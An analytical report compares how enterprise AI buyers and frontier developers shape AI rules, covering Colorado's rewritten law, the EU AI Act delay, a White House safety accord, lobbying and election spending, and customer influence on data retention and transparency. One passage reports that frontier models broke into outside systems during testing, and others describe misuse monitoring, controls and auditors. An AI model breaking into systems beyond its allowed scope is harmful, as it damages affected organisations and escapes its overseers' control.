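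The chief executives may still have made a delay easier to defend. Airbus and Mercedes-Benz employ people across Europe, so their complaints are harder to dismiss as self-interested lobbying by American technology companies. That could have affected how long the delay lasted, or how readily governments and the European Parliament accepted it. But nobody has published good evidence of what the Commission would have proposed without the letter, so it's safer to say that adopters added to the pressure than that they caused the delay.

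### The critics and the business reply

Critics say both rewrites leave people with less protection when AI decides something important about them. In Colorado, the privacy nonprofit EPIC objects to the loss of the duty of care, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general, and to the exemptions for whole industries (*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026). Rodriguez told senators that his own bill was "whittled down to no testing". Other critics wanted people to be able to sue companies that break the new law, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026).

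Businesses reply that the 2024 law was unworkable. Leach called the new law much more practical, and Furman thought it struck a reasonable balance. Dennis Dougherty, head of the state's union federation, said his coalition of labour and consumer groups, which represents some of the people the law is meant to protect, was "cautiously optimistic".

Goodwin argues that companies may do much of the old testing anyway. A developer that can't pass its liability for discrimination to its customers has a reason to look for bias before selling a tool, and a deployer has a similar reason to check the tool before using it. People can still sue under existing discrimination law.

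But a lawsuit requires someone to suspect discrimination and then prove it. A rejected applicant will learn that the employer used AI and can ask what kinds of data went into the decision, but won't see other applicants' results, which would show whether the tool rejects one group more often than another. The 2024 law would have required the employer to look for that pattern. The threat of a lawsuit is probably a weaker reason to test than a legal requirement, especially for small companies that don't expect anyone to sue.

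In Europe, more than a hundred civil-society groups, including European Digital Rights, attacked the wider Omnibus package in November 2025 as a rollback of digital rights. For people who apply for jobs or loans, the delay means 16 more months without the Act's safeguards for high-risk AI. The companies' best reply is that they can't sensibly prepare for the rules while the standards are unfinished. If a manufacturer spends €5 million on a compliance system in 2026 and the standards then require something different, it may have to spend much of that again.

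That is a good reason for some delay, but an awkward one for industry to rely on, because companies and consultancies supply most of the committee writing the standards. Critics can fairly say that industry benefited from delays in work it was helping to do. There's no good evidence that anyone slowed the work on purpose.

### What adopters tell governments in consultations

Written comments make it easier to compare what adopters and developers want, because both groups answer the same questions. In February 2025, the White House requested ideas for a national AI plan and received more than 10,000 comments.

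Adopters and developers agreed on a lot. Business Roundtable, which represents the chief executives of large U.S. companies, wanted national rules to replace differing state laws. So did bank associations, Google and OpenAI. OpenAI suggested exempting developers from state AI laws if they worked voluntarily with the federal government. This agreement makes it hard to attribute the administration's later campaign against state laws, including Colorado's, to either group.

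Their other requests differed more. Google and OpenAI wanted copyright law to let them train models on published work. Anthropic called for more electricity for data centres, tighter limits on chip exports and government tests of whether models create national security risks. Adopters were more concerned with the rules for using AI. Banks, for example, wanted supervisors to adapt their 2011 guidance on managing model risk, which was written before banks had chatbots.

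Among these commenters, Anthropic, a frontier developer, made the most prominent request for tests related to wide-scale risk. It had commercial reasons to want some of its proposals, such as limits on Chinese competitors' access to chips. Even so, the comments don't support the idea that customers were asking for strict testing and developers were resisting it.

Google also commented on the question that later divided Colorado's negotiators, arguing that deployers are often best placed to manage the risks of a particular use because the developer may know little about what a customer is doing with its model. That is true of the bank's chatbot. But the deployers who spoke to congressional staff in May 2026 complained that they can't see inside the systems they are responsible for. Both are right, which is a good reason to make each side share what it knows. Colorado's new law does this for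 a limited set of products.

The plan that the White House published in July 2025 included many ideas that developers had supported, such as faster approval of data centres, and also encouraged companies and agencies to adopt AI. A second consultation that autumn asked which federal regulations were holding AI back. That question suited banks, hospitals and airlines better, because they have to make AI comply with rules that regulators wrote for older technology.

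Adopters and sellers were also allied in Colorado's consultation on its new law. In October 2026, technology companies, banks and other business groups pressed the attorney general to revise his draft rules, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of companies' obligations (Crenshaw 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

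The Chamber had already won some changes. Crenshaw acknowledges that the October draft adopted a number of points from the previous round of comments. The attorney general kept the January 1 start date and offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The Chamber replied that the promise wasn't binding and asked him to write it into the rules.

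## How does adopters' influence compare with that of frontier developers?

Frontier developers have much more influence than enterprise buyers over the rules for building AI models. Buyers have more influence over the rules for using AI, partly because they have dealt with the same regulators for decades.

| Measure | Frontier developers | Enterprise buyers | Who seems to be ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
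| Access to officials | Meetings with the president and other heads of government | Regular contact with the regulators of their own industries | Developers on frontier models, buyers on sector rules |
| Money | Record lobbying by some developers, and tens of millions of dollars for elections | Many more organisations lobbying on AI, but no known election spending on a similar scale | Developers in elections; unclear in lobbying |
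| Technical information | How models behave in training and testing | How AI products fail in everyday work | Developers on most safety questions |
| Setting the agenda | Proposals for audits, shared testing standards and a slower pace | Frameworks for their own industries | Developers |
| Results | A voluntary accord that Meta's chief executive drafted, but also export controls and a federal investigation | Lighter or later rules for uses such as hiring | Roughly even |

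### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

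The companies promised four layers of control. Internal controls would monitor each model's abilities and behaviour for risks, including cyber, biological and chemical ones, and keep models from breaking into computer systems. An internal team would check that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator would also assess them. An independent committee of the board would receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

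The accord carries no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already doing some of what it covers or had promised to. Nolan (2026), in *AI's biggest players promise to police themselves at the White House*, thinks it goes slightly further than earlier voluntary commitments.

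The companies did not agree on dates until December 3, when they met with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the January date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for their work, so a company could hire an auditor in December and still have no findings a year later.

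Developers drafted much of Trump's AI industry pledge. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that it came out of a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the White House lunch, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gathered support for it. The process took about a week, while an international standard takes roughly three years.

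*Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) shows no bank, airline or drug maker among those who accepted, though it includes chipmakers, investors and ServiceNow, an integrator. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended, but neither company signed. Adopters may have been represented indirectly by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was also on the list and whose department had worked closely with banks on AI.

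The accord gives customers very little. If an auditor finds that a developer's controls failed to stop its model from breaking into other companies' systems, the auditor reports this to the developer's board committee. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) points out that the accord doesn't require the company to publish the result. A bank that uses the same model to run agents might not be told. A promise to warn affected customers would have addressed one of the complaints the Deployer Council's adviser made in November. But there's no good evidence that adopters had asked the White House for such a promise before the lunch, so their absence from the lunch may not explain the omission.

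### Meetings in Évian, Paris and Brussels

Developers have also had unusual access to other governments. In June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind addressed G7 leaders at a private lunch in Évian, France, which Sam Altman of OpenAI also attended. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) names six other technology executives who attended, including the heads of Mistral and the integrator Salesforce. It names no attendee who was a buyer in the strict sense.

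In November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, The Next Web reported. Google, Meta, the United States and China didn't sign. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. Those alerts could help a bank if they reached it quickly, but the Paris Call sets no deadlines.

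The EU ran a much more open process for its code of practice on general-purpose models. Independent experts led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 participants, including companies that build products on other companies' models, joined the opening meeting. But the European Commission also invited model developers to separate workshops with the experts who chaired the work, on the grounds that developers would have to follow the code. That is a fair reason, but the workshops also gave developers another chance to object to each draft. An airline that wanted more information about its supplier's model had to make its case in the larger groups or in writing.

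The extra workshops didn't give developers control of the result. Meta refused to sign the final code, which includes a chapter on the most serious risks.

### How much do they spend on lobbying?

U.S. lobbying reports list the subjects a lobbyist worked on and the total cost, but don't divide the cost by subject. If a bank spends $1 million on lobbyists who discuss taxes, mergers and AI, outsiders can't tell how much went to AI, so researchers have to count something else.

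Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying* uses a count of organisations by OpenSecrets, which tracks political money. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, counts lobbyists in *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* estimates what outside lobbying firms earned. In *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), Issue One, which campaigns to reduce money's influence on politics, adds up spending by a fixed list of companies.

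| Source | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Truthout | 774 organisations in 2025 | Organisations whose lobbyists reported representing them on AI |
| Public Citizen | More than 3,500 lobbyists in 2025 | Anyone who reported lobbying on AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles at least once |
| Bloomberg Government | Almost $92 million in the first nine months of 2025 | Outside firms' revenue from AI-related issues, without companies' own lobbying staff |
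| Issue One | $20 million in the first quarter of 2026 | Lobbying by 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations |

Public Citizen's count is the most useful for comparing industries. Two hundred software and services companies accounted for 30% of the lobbyists, or about 1,050. The other 2,450 or so worked for industries such as health care, finance, manufacturing and defence, but they didn't necessarily represent adopters of AI. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* includes lobbying on data centres and self-driving vehicles, so the count could include a power company that wants to supply a data centre or a carmaker that wants permission to test driverless cars. It also gives a lobbyist who mentioned AI once the same weight as one who worked on it all year.

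Totals for "Big Tech" have the opposite problem, because they include a lot of lobbying that isn't about AI. Issue One found that eight companies spent $71 million on lobbying in 2025, according to Particle News' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. Meta spent $26.3 million of that, and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, spent $8.3 million while its U.S. business was under threat. OpenAI spent just under $3 million, or about 4% of the total.

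Anthropic and OpenAI do little besides AI, so their lobbying reports are easier to interpret. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its federal lobbying to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its to $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly their usual amounts. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two companies' combined second-quarter spending of $3.17 million was a record. Lobbying by major AI companies jumped again in the third quarter (POGO, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026). Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any big technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

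These sums are small for the companies involved. Anthropic spent about two cents on lobbying for every $100 of revenue in the first half of 2026. A large bank could easily match that spending, so banks probably weren't kept out of the White House lunch by a lack of money. The published totals may also miss the most important contacts. For example, Zuckerberg's conversation with the Speaker at a state dinner would have cost Meta almost nothing.

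### Did election money work?

AI companies' executives and investors have spent much more on elections than the leading developers have on lobbying. Most of the election money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but aren't supposed to coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network, favors light regulation and a single national set of rules. Its major donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, supports stronger safeguards.

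AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) reports that AI companies and wealthy individuals in the industry gave over $180 million, including donations to groups that don't disclose where their money comes from. The second figure counts donations rather than spending, and a group can save a donation or spend it on something other than an election. Adding the two figures would also count many of the same dollars twice.

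Much of the spending went to one race. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, used federal records to count $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who co-wrote New York's law on frontier models. Stan gives slightly higher figures for that race, reporting that Public First spent about $15 million to support Bores and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat him.

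Bores lost to a Democrat who had also campaigned on AI safety. The two sides wanted opposite things, so it would be misleading to treat their combined $23 million as influence for "the AI industry". If their advertising was equally effective, about $8 million on each side cancelled out, leaving roughly $7 million in favour of a candidate who supported regulation.

Leading the Future then lost the competitive general election race on which it had spent the most, a Senate race in South Carolina where it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican candidate. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) counts about $4 billion of outside spending on House and Senate races, of which the two networks of AI super PACs accounted for about 2%. Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

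Election money could still influence members of Congress who are never targeted by an attack ad but want to avoid one. Adopters don't seem to have an equivalent threat on AI. Banks and manufacturers also give to candidates, but they want many things from them besides AI policy.

### What each side knows

Officials who write rules for frontier models depend heavily on the companies that build them. PYMNTS reports that in the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during testing, and that some of the affected organisations never noticed. The developers could tell a regulator about attacks those organisations hadn't detected, and could explain what the tests were for and which safeguards had failed.

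The December 3 meeting at the White House also touched on cryptography, which banks use to protect payments. Officials and the six companies repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat." Banks would lose a great deal if that view were wrong, but the White House named no bank among the participants. Banks may have had separate briefings, which they would have needed to judge the risk.

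Adopters have better information than developers about everyday use. A hospital can count how often its doctors overrule an AI tool, and a bank can count complaints about its chatbot. Developers may never see this evidence, which regulators need to write sensible rules for medicine or lending. The same evidence is much less useful for deciding how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

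### Who decides what governments discuss?

Developers have been very good at getting their proposals onto governments' agendas. At the G7 lunch in June, they proposed a U.S.-led coalition, excluding China, on AI rules and standards. Amodei wanted the countries to cooperate on access to frontier models, the chip trade, and risks such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Altman asked for an international forum to set common testing standards and provide expert analysis.

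Audits moved from proposal to agreement quickly once developers supported them. In early 2026, Brundage and colleagues made a detailed case for auditing frontier developers. In September, Amodei backed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, and by the end of the month outside auditing was part of the White House accord. Independent researchers developed much of the idea, but support from a developer's chief executive probably helped it reach the president.

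Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to create their own standards body for AI safety. Nolan relays a report that they hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early 2027, after an earlier effort by OpenAI and Anthropic stalled. Such a body could settle what counts as an adequate safety test long before an ISO committee does. It could also save buyers from comparing three different sets of claims. But if only developers write the standard, they may leave out things that mostly benefit customers, such as notice when a model changes. Adopters would find it easier to ask for seats on the body before it publishes its first standard than to get that standard changed afterwards.

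In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would require frontier developers to assess their models' risks and accept testing by outside evaluators, including some working inside the company. The government would be able to block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. No adopter or group of adopters seems to have published a comparably detailed plan for frontier models.

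David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that its rules would protect the companies they cover. Anthropic could more easily afford a fixed cost, such as a permanent evaluation team, than a new competitor could. But the waiting period would also slow Anthropic down, so the plan can't simply be an attempt to gain an advantage.

Developers also disagree among themselves. Nolan notes that Amodei and Altman have asked for a slower pace, while Zuckerberg and Huang oppose regulation. Trump has sided mostly with Zuckerberg and Huang, which helps explain why the government adopted a voluntary version of outside auditing while Amodei's legislative plan remains a proposal.

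### The case for adopters

Governments talk to frontier developers partly because they are worried about what developers are building, so a meeting with the president isn't necessarily a sign of power. Their chief executives' access also didn't prevent government action against OpenAI and Anthropic. Days before the G7 lunch, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to cut off international access to its newest models, Mythos and Fable, over national security concerns. The day after the White House lunch, the Federal Trade Commission disclosed an investigation into both companies.

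Adopters' older relationships may be more useful for ordinary rules. A bank deals with its supervisor all year, whether or not AI is in the news, and the supervisor already understands its business. Powerful associations also represent the bank. Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* lists both the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and Meta among the ten biggest lobbying spenders of 2025. Adopters also operate in almost every congressional district, so a legislator who has never met a frontier developer probably knows several hospital managers and factory owners.

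The results partly support this argument. Adopters got lighter duties in Colorado, and in Europe they got more time to prepare for rules on uses such as hiring, while the rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. But developers also favoured many of those changes. There are far fewer examples of adopters winning something that would cost developers money, and the best so far is Colorado's rule on notice of updates.

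Close ties to a regulator can also bring adopters more work. Bank supervisors responded to the cyber risks of frontier AI months before the White House accord, according to PYMNTS. The European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until October 31 to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks. The original accord contained no deadline as firm, and this one applied to the banks that might be attacked rather than to the companies building the models.

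### When a supplier is also a buyer

Comparisons between adopters and frontier developers depend heavily on how one classifies companies such as Microsoft, which both use and sell AI. Microsoft spent about $5 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $5.75 million. Counting Microsoft as an adopter makes the two groups nearly equal, while counting it as a developer raises the developers' total to about $10.75 million and leaves no adopter spending in the sample. Neither comparison is fair, because the sample has only three companies and Microsoft lobbies on much more than AI.

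Microsoft's interests change with the rule under discussion, so splitting its spending in half wouldn't solve the problem. Microsoft would benefit as a buyer from a rule that made developers warn customers before changing a model, but it would also have to send those warnings to its own customers, who far outnumber its suppliers. It might oppose the rule even if its own engineers would like the warnings. It would have little reason to act like a buyer on a rule that let companies train models on published work.

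A better comparison would look at one proposed rule at a time and sort companies by whether they would have to comply with it, benefit from it, or both. General Motors might count as a buyer under a rule requiring notice of model changes, but as a supplier under a rule on the safety of driverless cars. The comparison would also need to sort trade associations this way, since the Chamber's position on incident notices could depend on whether its members mostly expect to send or receive them.

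## Has customer demand changed developers' safety practices?

Customer demand has changed how developers handle business customers' data and who pays when someone sues over copyright. There is much less evidence that it has changed how developers test for or guard against wide-scale risks. The main exception came in 2026, when Anthropic redesigned one of its misuse safeguards after business customers objected to it.

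### What would count as evidence?

Suppose several banks ask a developer to stop training on their data, and it stops three months later. The request may have caused the change, but so might a privacy law that took effect at the same time. The case for customer demand is stronger if:

- customers asked before the developer acted
- the developer names customers as a reason
- developers with different customers behave differently, or one developer treats businesses and consumers differently
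- no other explanation fits better, such as a law, a rival's move or the developer's own beliefs

Each of these tests has weaknesses. Companies like to say they listen to customers, whether or not they do. Buyers mostly negotiate in private, so their demands may leave no public trace. Rivalry is especially hard to separate from demand, because a developer that copies a competitor's offer to avoid losing customers is also responding to those customers.

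In the table below, "strong" means the evidence passes most of the tests and no other explanation fits better. "Partial" means it passes some, or another explanation fits about as well. "Absent" means there is no good public evidence, though customers may still have had an effect.

| Practice | Main reason to credit customers | Main rival explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not training on business data | Businesses get better terms than consumers | Competition from Microsoft | Strong |
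| Letting customers hold the records used to detect misuse | Customers objected, then helped with the redesign | A similar offer from OpenAI | Strong |
| Copyright indemnities | Customers were asking about the risk | Developers copying one another | Strong |
| Choosing training data more carefully | A few sellers advertise it to businesses | Lawsuits by copyright owners | Partial for those sellers, absent for frontier developers |
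| Publishing more about models | Some business-only sellers disclose far more | Company choice | Partial |
| Safety frameworks and tests for dangerous abilities | None found in developers' main explanations | Promises to governments, law and developers' beliefs | Absent |
| Delayed or restricted releases | Some early users benefit from delay | Fear of misuse | Absent |

By the same tests, the evidence is partial for ISO certificates and absent for the evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

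### Training on business data

Before March 1, 2023, OpenAI could use text that companies sent through its application programming interface (API), which connects other software to its models, to improve those models unless a company opted out. On that date, OpenAI reversed the default and promised not to use the text for this purpose unless a company opted in. It described the change as one result of six months of feedback from API customers.

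Company bans on ChatGPT came too late to explain OpenAI's March 2023 API change. JPMorgan Chase and several other banks restricted their employees' use of ChatGPT in February, only days before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's six months of feedback would have begun before ChatGPT launched. Samsung's ban came in May, after engineers had pasted confidential source code into the chatbot, and Apple restricted it the same month. The bans were also mainly about the ChatGPT app, not the API.

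The bans are a better explanation for ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI launched that August with a promise not to train on business customers' conversations. A company that had banned the ordinary app could now buy a version without the feature it was worried about. OpenAI had also let all ChatGPT users opt out of training in April, but that probably had more to do with Italy's data protection authority, which had blocked ChatGPT at the end of March and wanted people to have more control over their data.

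Customer demand explains the business terms much better than privacy law does. Privacy law mainly protects individuals, so it would be an odd reason for a bank to get better terms than a person using the free app. But businesses do get better terms, and Anthropic widened the gap in August 2025 when it asked consumers to let it train on their chats, with permission switched on by default, and left its business terms unchanged.

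Competition gave customers some leverage. Microsoft was already selling OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and promising not to train them on customers' data, so a bank that disliked OpenAI's terms could get much the same models from Microsoft. The improvement has lasted, since both OpenAI and Anthropic still rule out training on business data by default.

### The safeguard that customers got changed

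Some business customers also negotiate zero data retention, where the developer doesn't store their prompts or the model's replies. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* set a 30-day retention period for safety purposes, starting on June 9, 2026, on every platform that offered its most capable models, including the newly released Fable 5. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements, though Anthropic promised not to train on the data and to log any access by its staff.

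The rule existed for a good safety reason. A criminal who steals a bank employee's login could use the bank's account to plan a cyberattack through 200 small requests, none of which looks alarming alone. If Anthropic deletes each request immediately, it may never notice the pattern. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that some real cases of misuse involved stolen business credentials, and that such misuse is difficult to detect without monitoring.

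Customers objected to Anthropic's data retention requirement. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that the rule made it hard for businesses to use Anthropic's best models with sensitive information. *Zero, with an asterisk*, an article on an obscure website, says that the day after Fable 5's release, Microsoft told its own employees not to use the model for work, even though Microsoft resells it. That claim needs a better source. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Anthropic later changed the rule because of customers' concerns.

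Twelve weeks after the rule took effect, Anthropic announced a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with its cloud partners and more than 100 customers in industries such as finance, health care and manufacturing. Customers still have to keep records that Anthropic's systems can check for misuse, but according to The Stack, they can store these records in their own cloud accounts and decide how long to keep them. A bank can also hold the encryption keys itself and choose fully automated review.

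"We helped shape these safeguards because our industry needs them," said Munish Kumar Sharma, chief information security officer of the U.S. bank Wells Fargo, quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Anthropic doesn't charge for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage.

While customers waited for the new system, Anthropic let eligible ones use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that by November 23, business customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

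This is the best evidence that enterprise buyers have changed a frontier developer's approach to wide-scale risk. The objections came before the change, Anthropic described its customers' part in the design, and a bank that helped has confirmed it. Anthropic also treated business customers differently from consumers, whose conversations it already kept and whose terms stayed the same.

OpenAI may be partly responsible for Anthropic's policy. Willing and The Stack both report that OpenAI had adopted a similar one first. But OpenAI's offer would have worried Anthropic mainly because customers could switch to it. As with Microsoft's terms in 2023, a competitor made customers' complaints harder to ignore.

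The dispute may also have cost Anthropic sales. Mowshowitz points out that the company discusses Fable's retention problems in its securities filing, and he lists them among the likely reasons its revenue grew by "only" 45% in the third quarter. He also mentions disappointing Claude models and a strong competitor from OpenAI, so it isn't clear how much the retention rule mattered.

Customers wanted privacy and weren't asking for more protection against wide-scale risk, so Anthropic had to find a way to watch for misuse that they would accept. They influenced the safeguard, but that doesn't show that they would have asked Anthropic to create one.

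### Copyright indemnities

Developers and other AI companies began offering copyright indemnities to business customers in 2023. Adobe announced one in June for its image generator, Firefly. Microsoft followed in September, Google in October, OpenAI in November and Anthropic in December, with its new terms taking effect in January 2024.

Microsoft said customers had been asking whether they could use its AI tools without worrying about copyright claims. Their concern was reasonable, because artists, authors and the photo agency Getty Images had already sued AI companies that year. The protection was also aimed at paying businesses. OpenAI's version covered ChatGPT Enterprise and its API, but not free ChatGPT.

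The companies were clearly copying one another, but they were also competing for customers who cared about the same risk. Customer demand is therefore a good explanation for the indemnities, but a much weaker one for how frontier developers choose their training data.

A developer that must pay for copyright claims against its customers has a reason to stop its model from reproducing protected text. Microsoft promised to cover such claims only if customers used the filters built into its products. But a bank with an indemnity has less reason to ask where the training data came from, because it no longer expects to pay if using that data infringed copyright.

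Copyright owners can put more direct pressure on developers than customers can. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors and publishers over its use of pirated books. Their claims did not depend on a customer having used a disputed passage.

Some sellers advertise how carefully they source their training data. Adobe trained Firefly on licensed images and works no longer under copyright, then marketed it as safe for commercial use. IBM tells businesses that it matters when competitors train on pirated data. Both companies probably expect customers to reward careful sourcing, but neither trains the most capable general-purpose models.

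### Do developers that sell to businesses disclose more?

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton scored 13 AI developers on how much they disclose to the public. Their index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers 100 items, including training data, risk tests and rules for users. A company got a point for each item on which it disclosed enough.

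Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers collected public information on the other six with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then correct mistakes or disclose more, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

Companies averaged 41 out of 100 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. The four that sell only to businesses averaged 68, with IBM at 95, Writer at 72, AI21 Labs at 66 and Amazon at 39. Seven companies with both business and consumer products averaged about 30, and two consumer companies averaged about 22. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers need more information because they build on the models and take on some of the risk, but they didn't test that explanation.

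Writer offers some support for the idea that customer demand has changed developers' safety practices. Habib (2024), the company's chief executive, says in *I've read over 100 AI requests for proposals from major companies* that these documents, in which buyers list what they want from suppliers, informed Writer's trust and safety programmes. She has a reason to flatter her customers, but her account connects buyers' questions with the practices of a company that scored well.

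Frontier developers fit the pattern less well. Under the study's definition, Amazon sells its models only to businesses, yet it scored slightly below Google, which sells to businesses and consumers. That definition also puts Anthropic in the same group as xAI, because both have a consumer app and an API, even though Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses. A better classification would use each company's share of revenue from business customers.

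The subject of the disclosures matters too. The table averages the study's scores for the four business-only sellers and for three frontier developers.

| Subject | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| How the company gets its training data | 67% | 22% |
| Computing power used | 58% | 4% |
| Risks and risk tests | 60% | 47% |
| Safeguards built into the model | 60% | 67% |
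| Monitoring after release | 79% | 57% |

Companies that sell only to businesses score far higher than frontier developers on data and computing power. Their lead is much smaller on risks, and they score lower on safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 60% on risks, the same as the business-only average, but Google's 20% pulls the frontier developers' average down. Demand from business customers might therefore explain why IBM describes its training data so thoroughly, but it doesn't explain well which companies publish tests of dangerous abilities.

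Even the overall gap could have other causes. All four business-only sellers wrote their own reports, which generally helped companies' scores. That can't explain the whole gap, because Google, Meta and OpenAI also wrote their own and averaged only about 35. But four companies are a very small sample, and IBM's score alone raises the group's average by nine points.

Companies that sell to businesses may also prefer to answer customers in private. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) warned that companies focused on business customers prioritize disclosing information directly to those customers, who may care less about what the public sees. One company that refused to take part in the 2025 index argued that this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for enterprise-focused companies. Customer demand might therefore produce better private answers without improving public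 disclosure.

The comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI supports the customer explanation a little better. Anthropic scored 46 and OpenAI 35, and Anthropic earned a larger share of its revenue from businesses at the time. Anthropic disclosed enough on all but two of the items where OpenAI did. But its founders also had strong views about AI safety, which could explain the difference just as well.

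The trend over time doesn't support the customer-demand explanation either. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025, while companies were buying much more AI. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's score fell by 14 points and Anthropic's by five. The researchers had made the test harder and replaced more than half of the items, so the drop in scores overstates the real decline. Still, some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously disclosed. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to fix many of the gaps.

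### Dangerous abilities and delayed releases

In their safety frameworks, frontier developers explain which dangerous abilities they test for and what protections they will add if a model has them. A framework might require extra security before a company releases a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

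Governments and the developers' own beliefs explain these frameworks better than customer demand does. Anthropic and OpenAI had made safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, and Britain held an international summit on AI safety that November. Anthropic (2025) presents its framework in an account of how it meets voluntary commitments. The company's legal form also reflects its founders' aims. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation that must balance shareholders' interests with developing AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

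Law has influenced later versions of safety frameworks. Wan and colleagues found that Google added harmful manipulation to the risks in its framework, which matched the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. A bank might want its supplier to test for manipulation, but the match with the code suggests that the EU prompted the change.

It is even harder to credit buyers for tests of dangerous abilities. In the 2025 Index, only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI had tested a model's risks before release and published the results at the time. Two of these companies sold only to businesses and two also sold to consumers, so there was no clear divide by type of customer. Such tests may also matter to governments, employees and the developers themselves.

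Developers sometimes accept a commercial cost for safeguards. Forrester reports that Fable 5 could block questions about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry and send them to an older model, Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, this happened in less than 5% of sessions. A drug maker with a legitimate question about a toxin might therefore get a worse answer than it had paid for. Some customers may accept this for the public's sake, but a drug maker wouldn't obviously request it.

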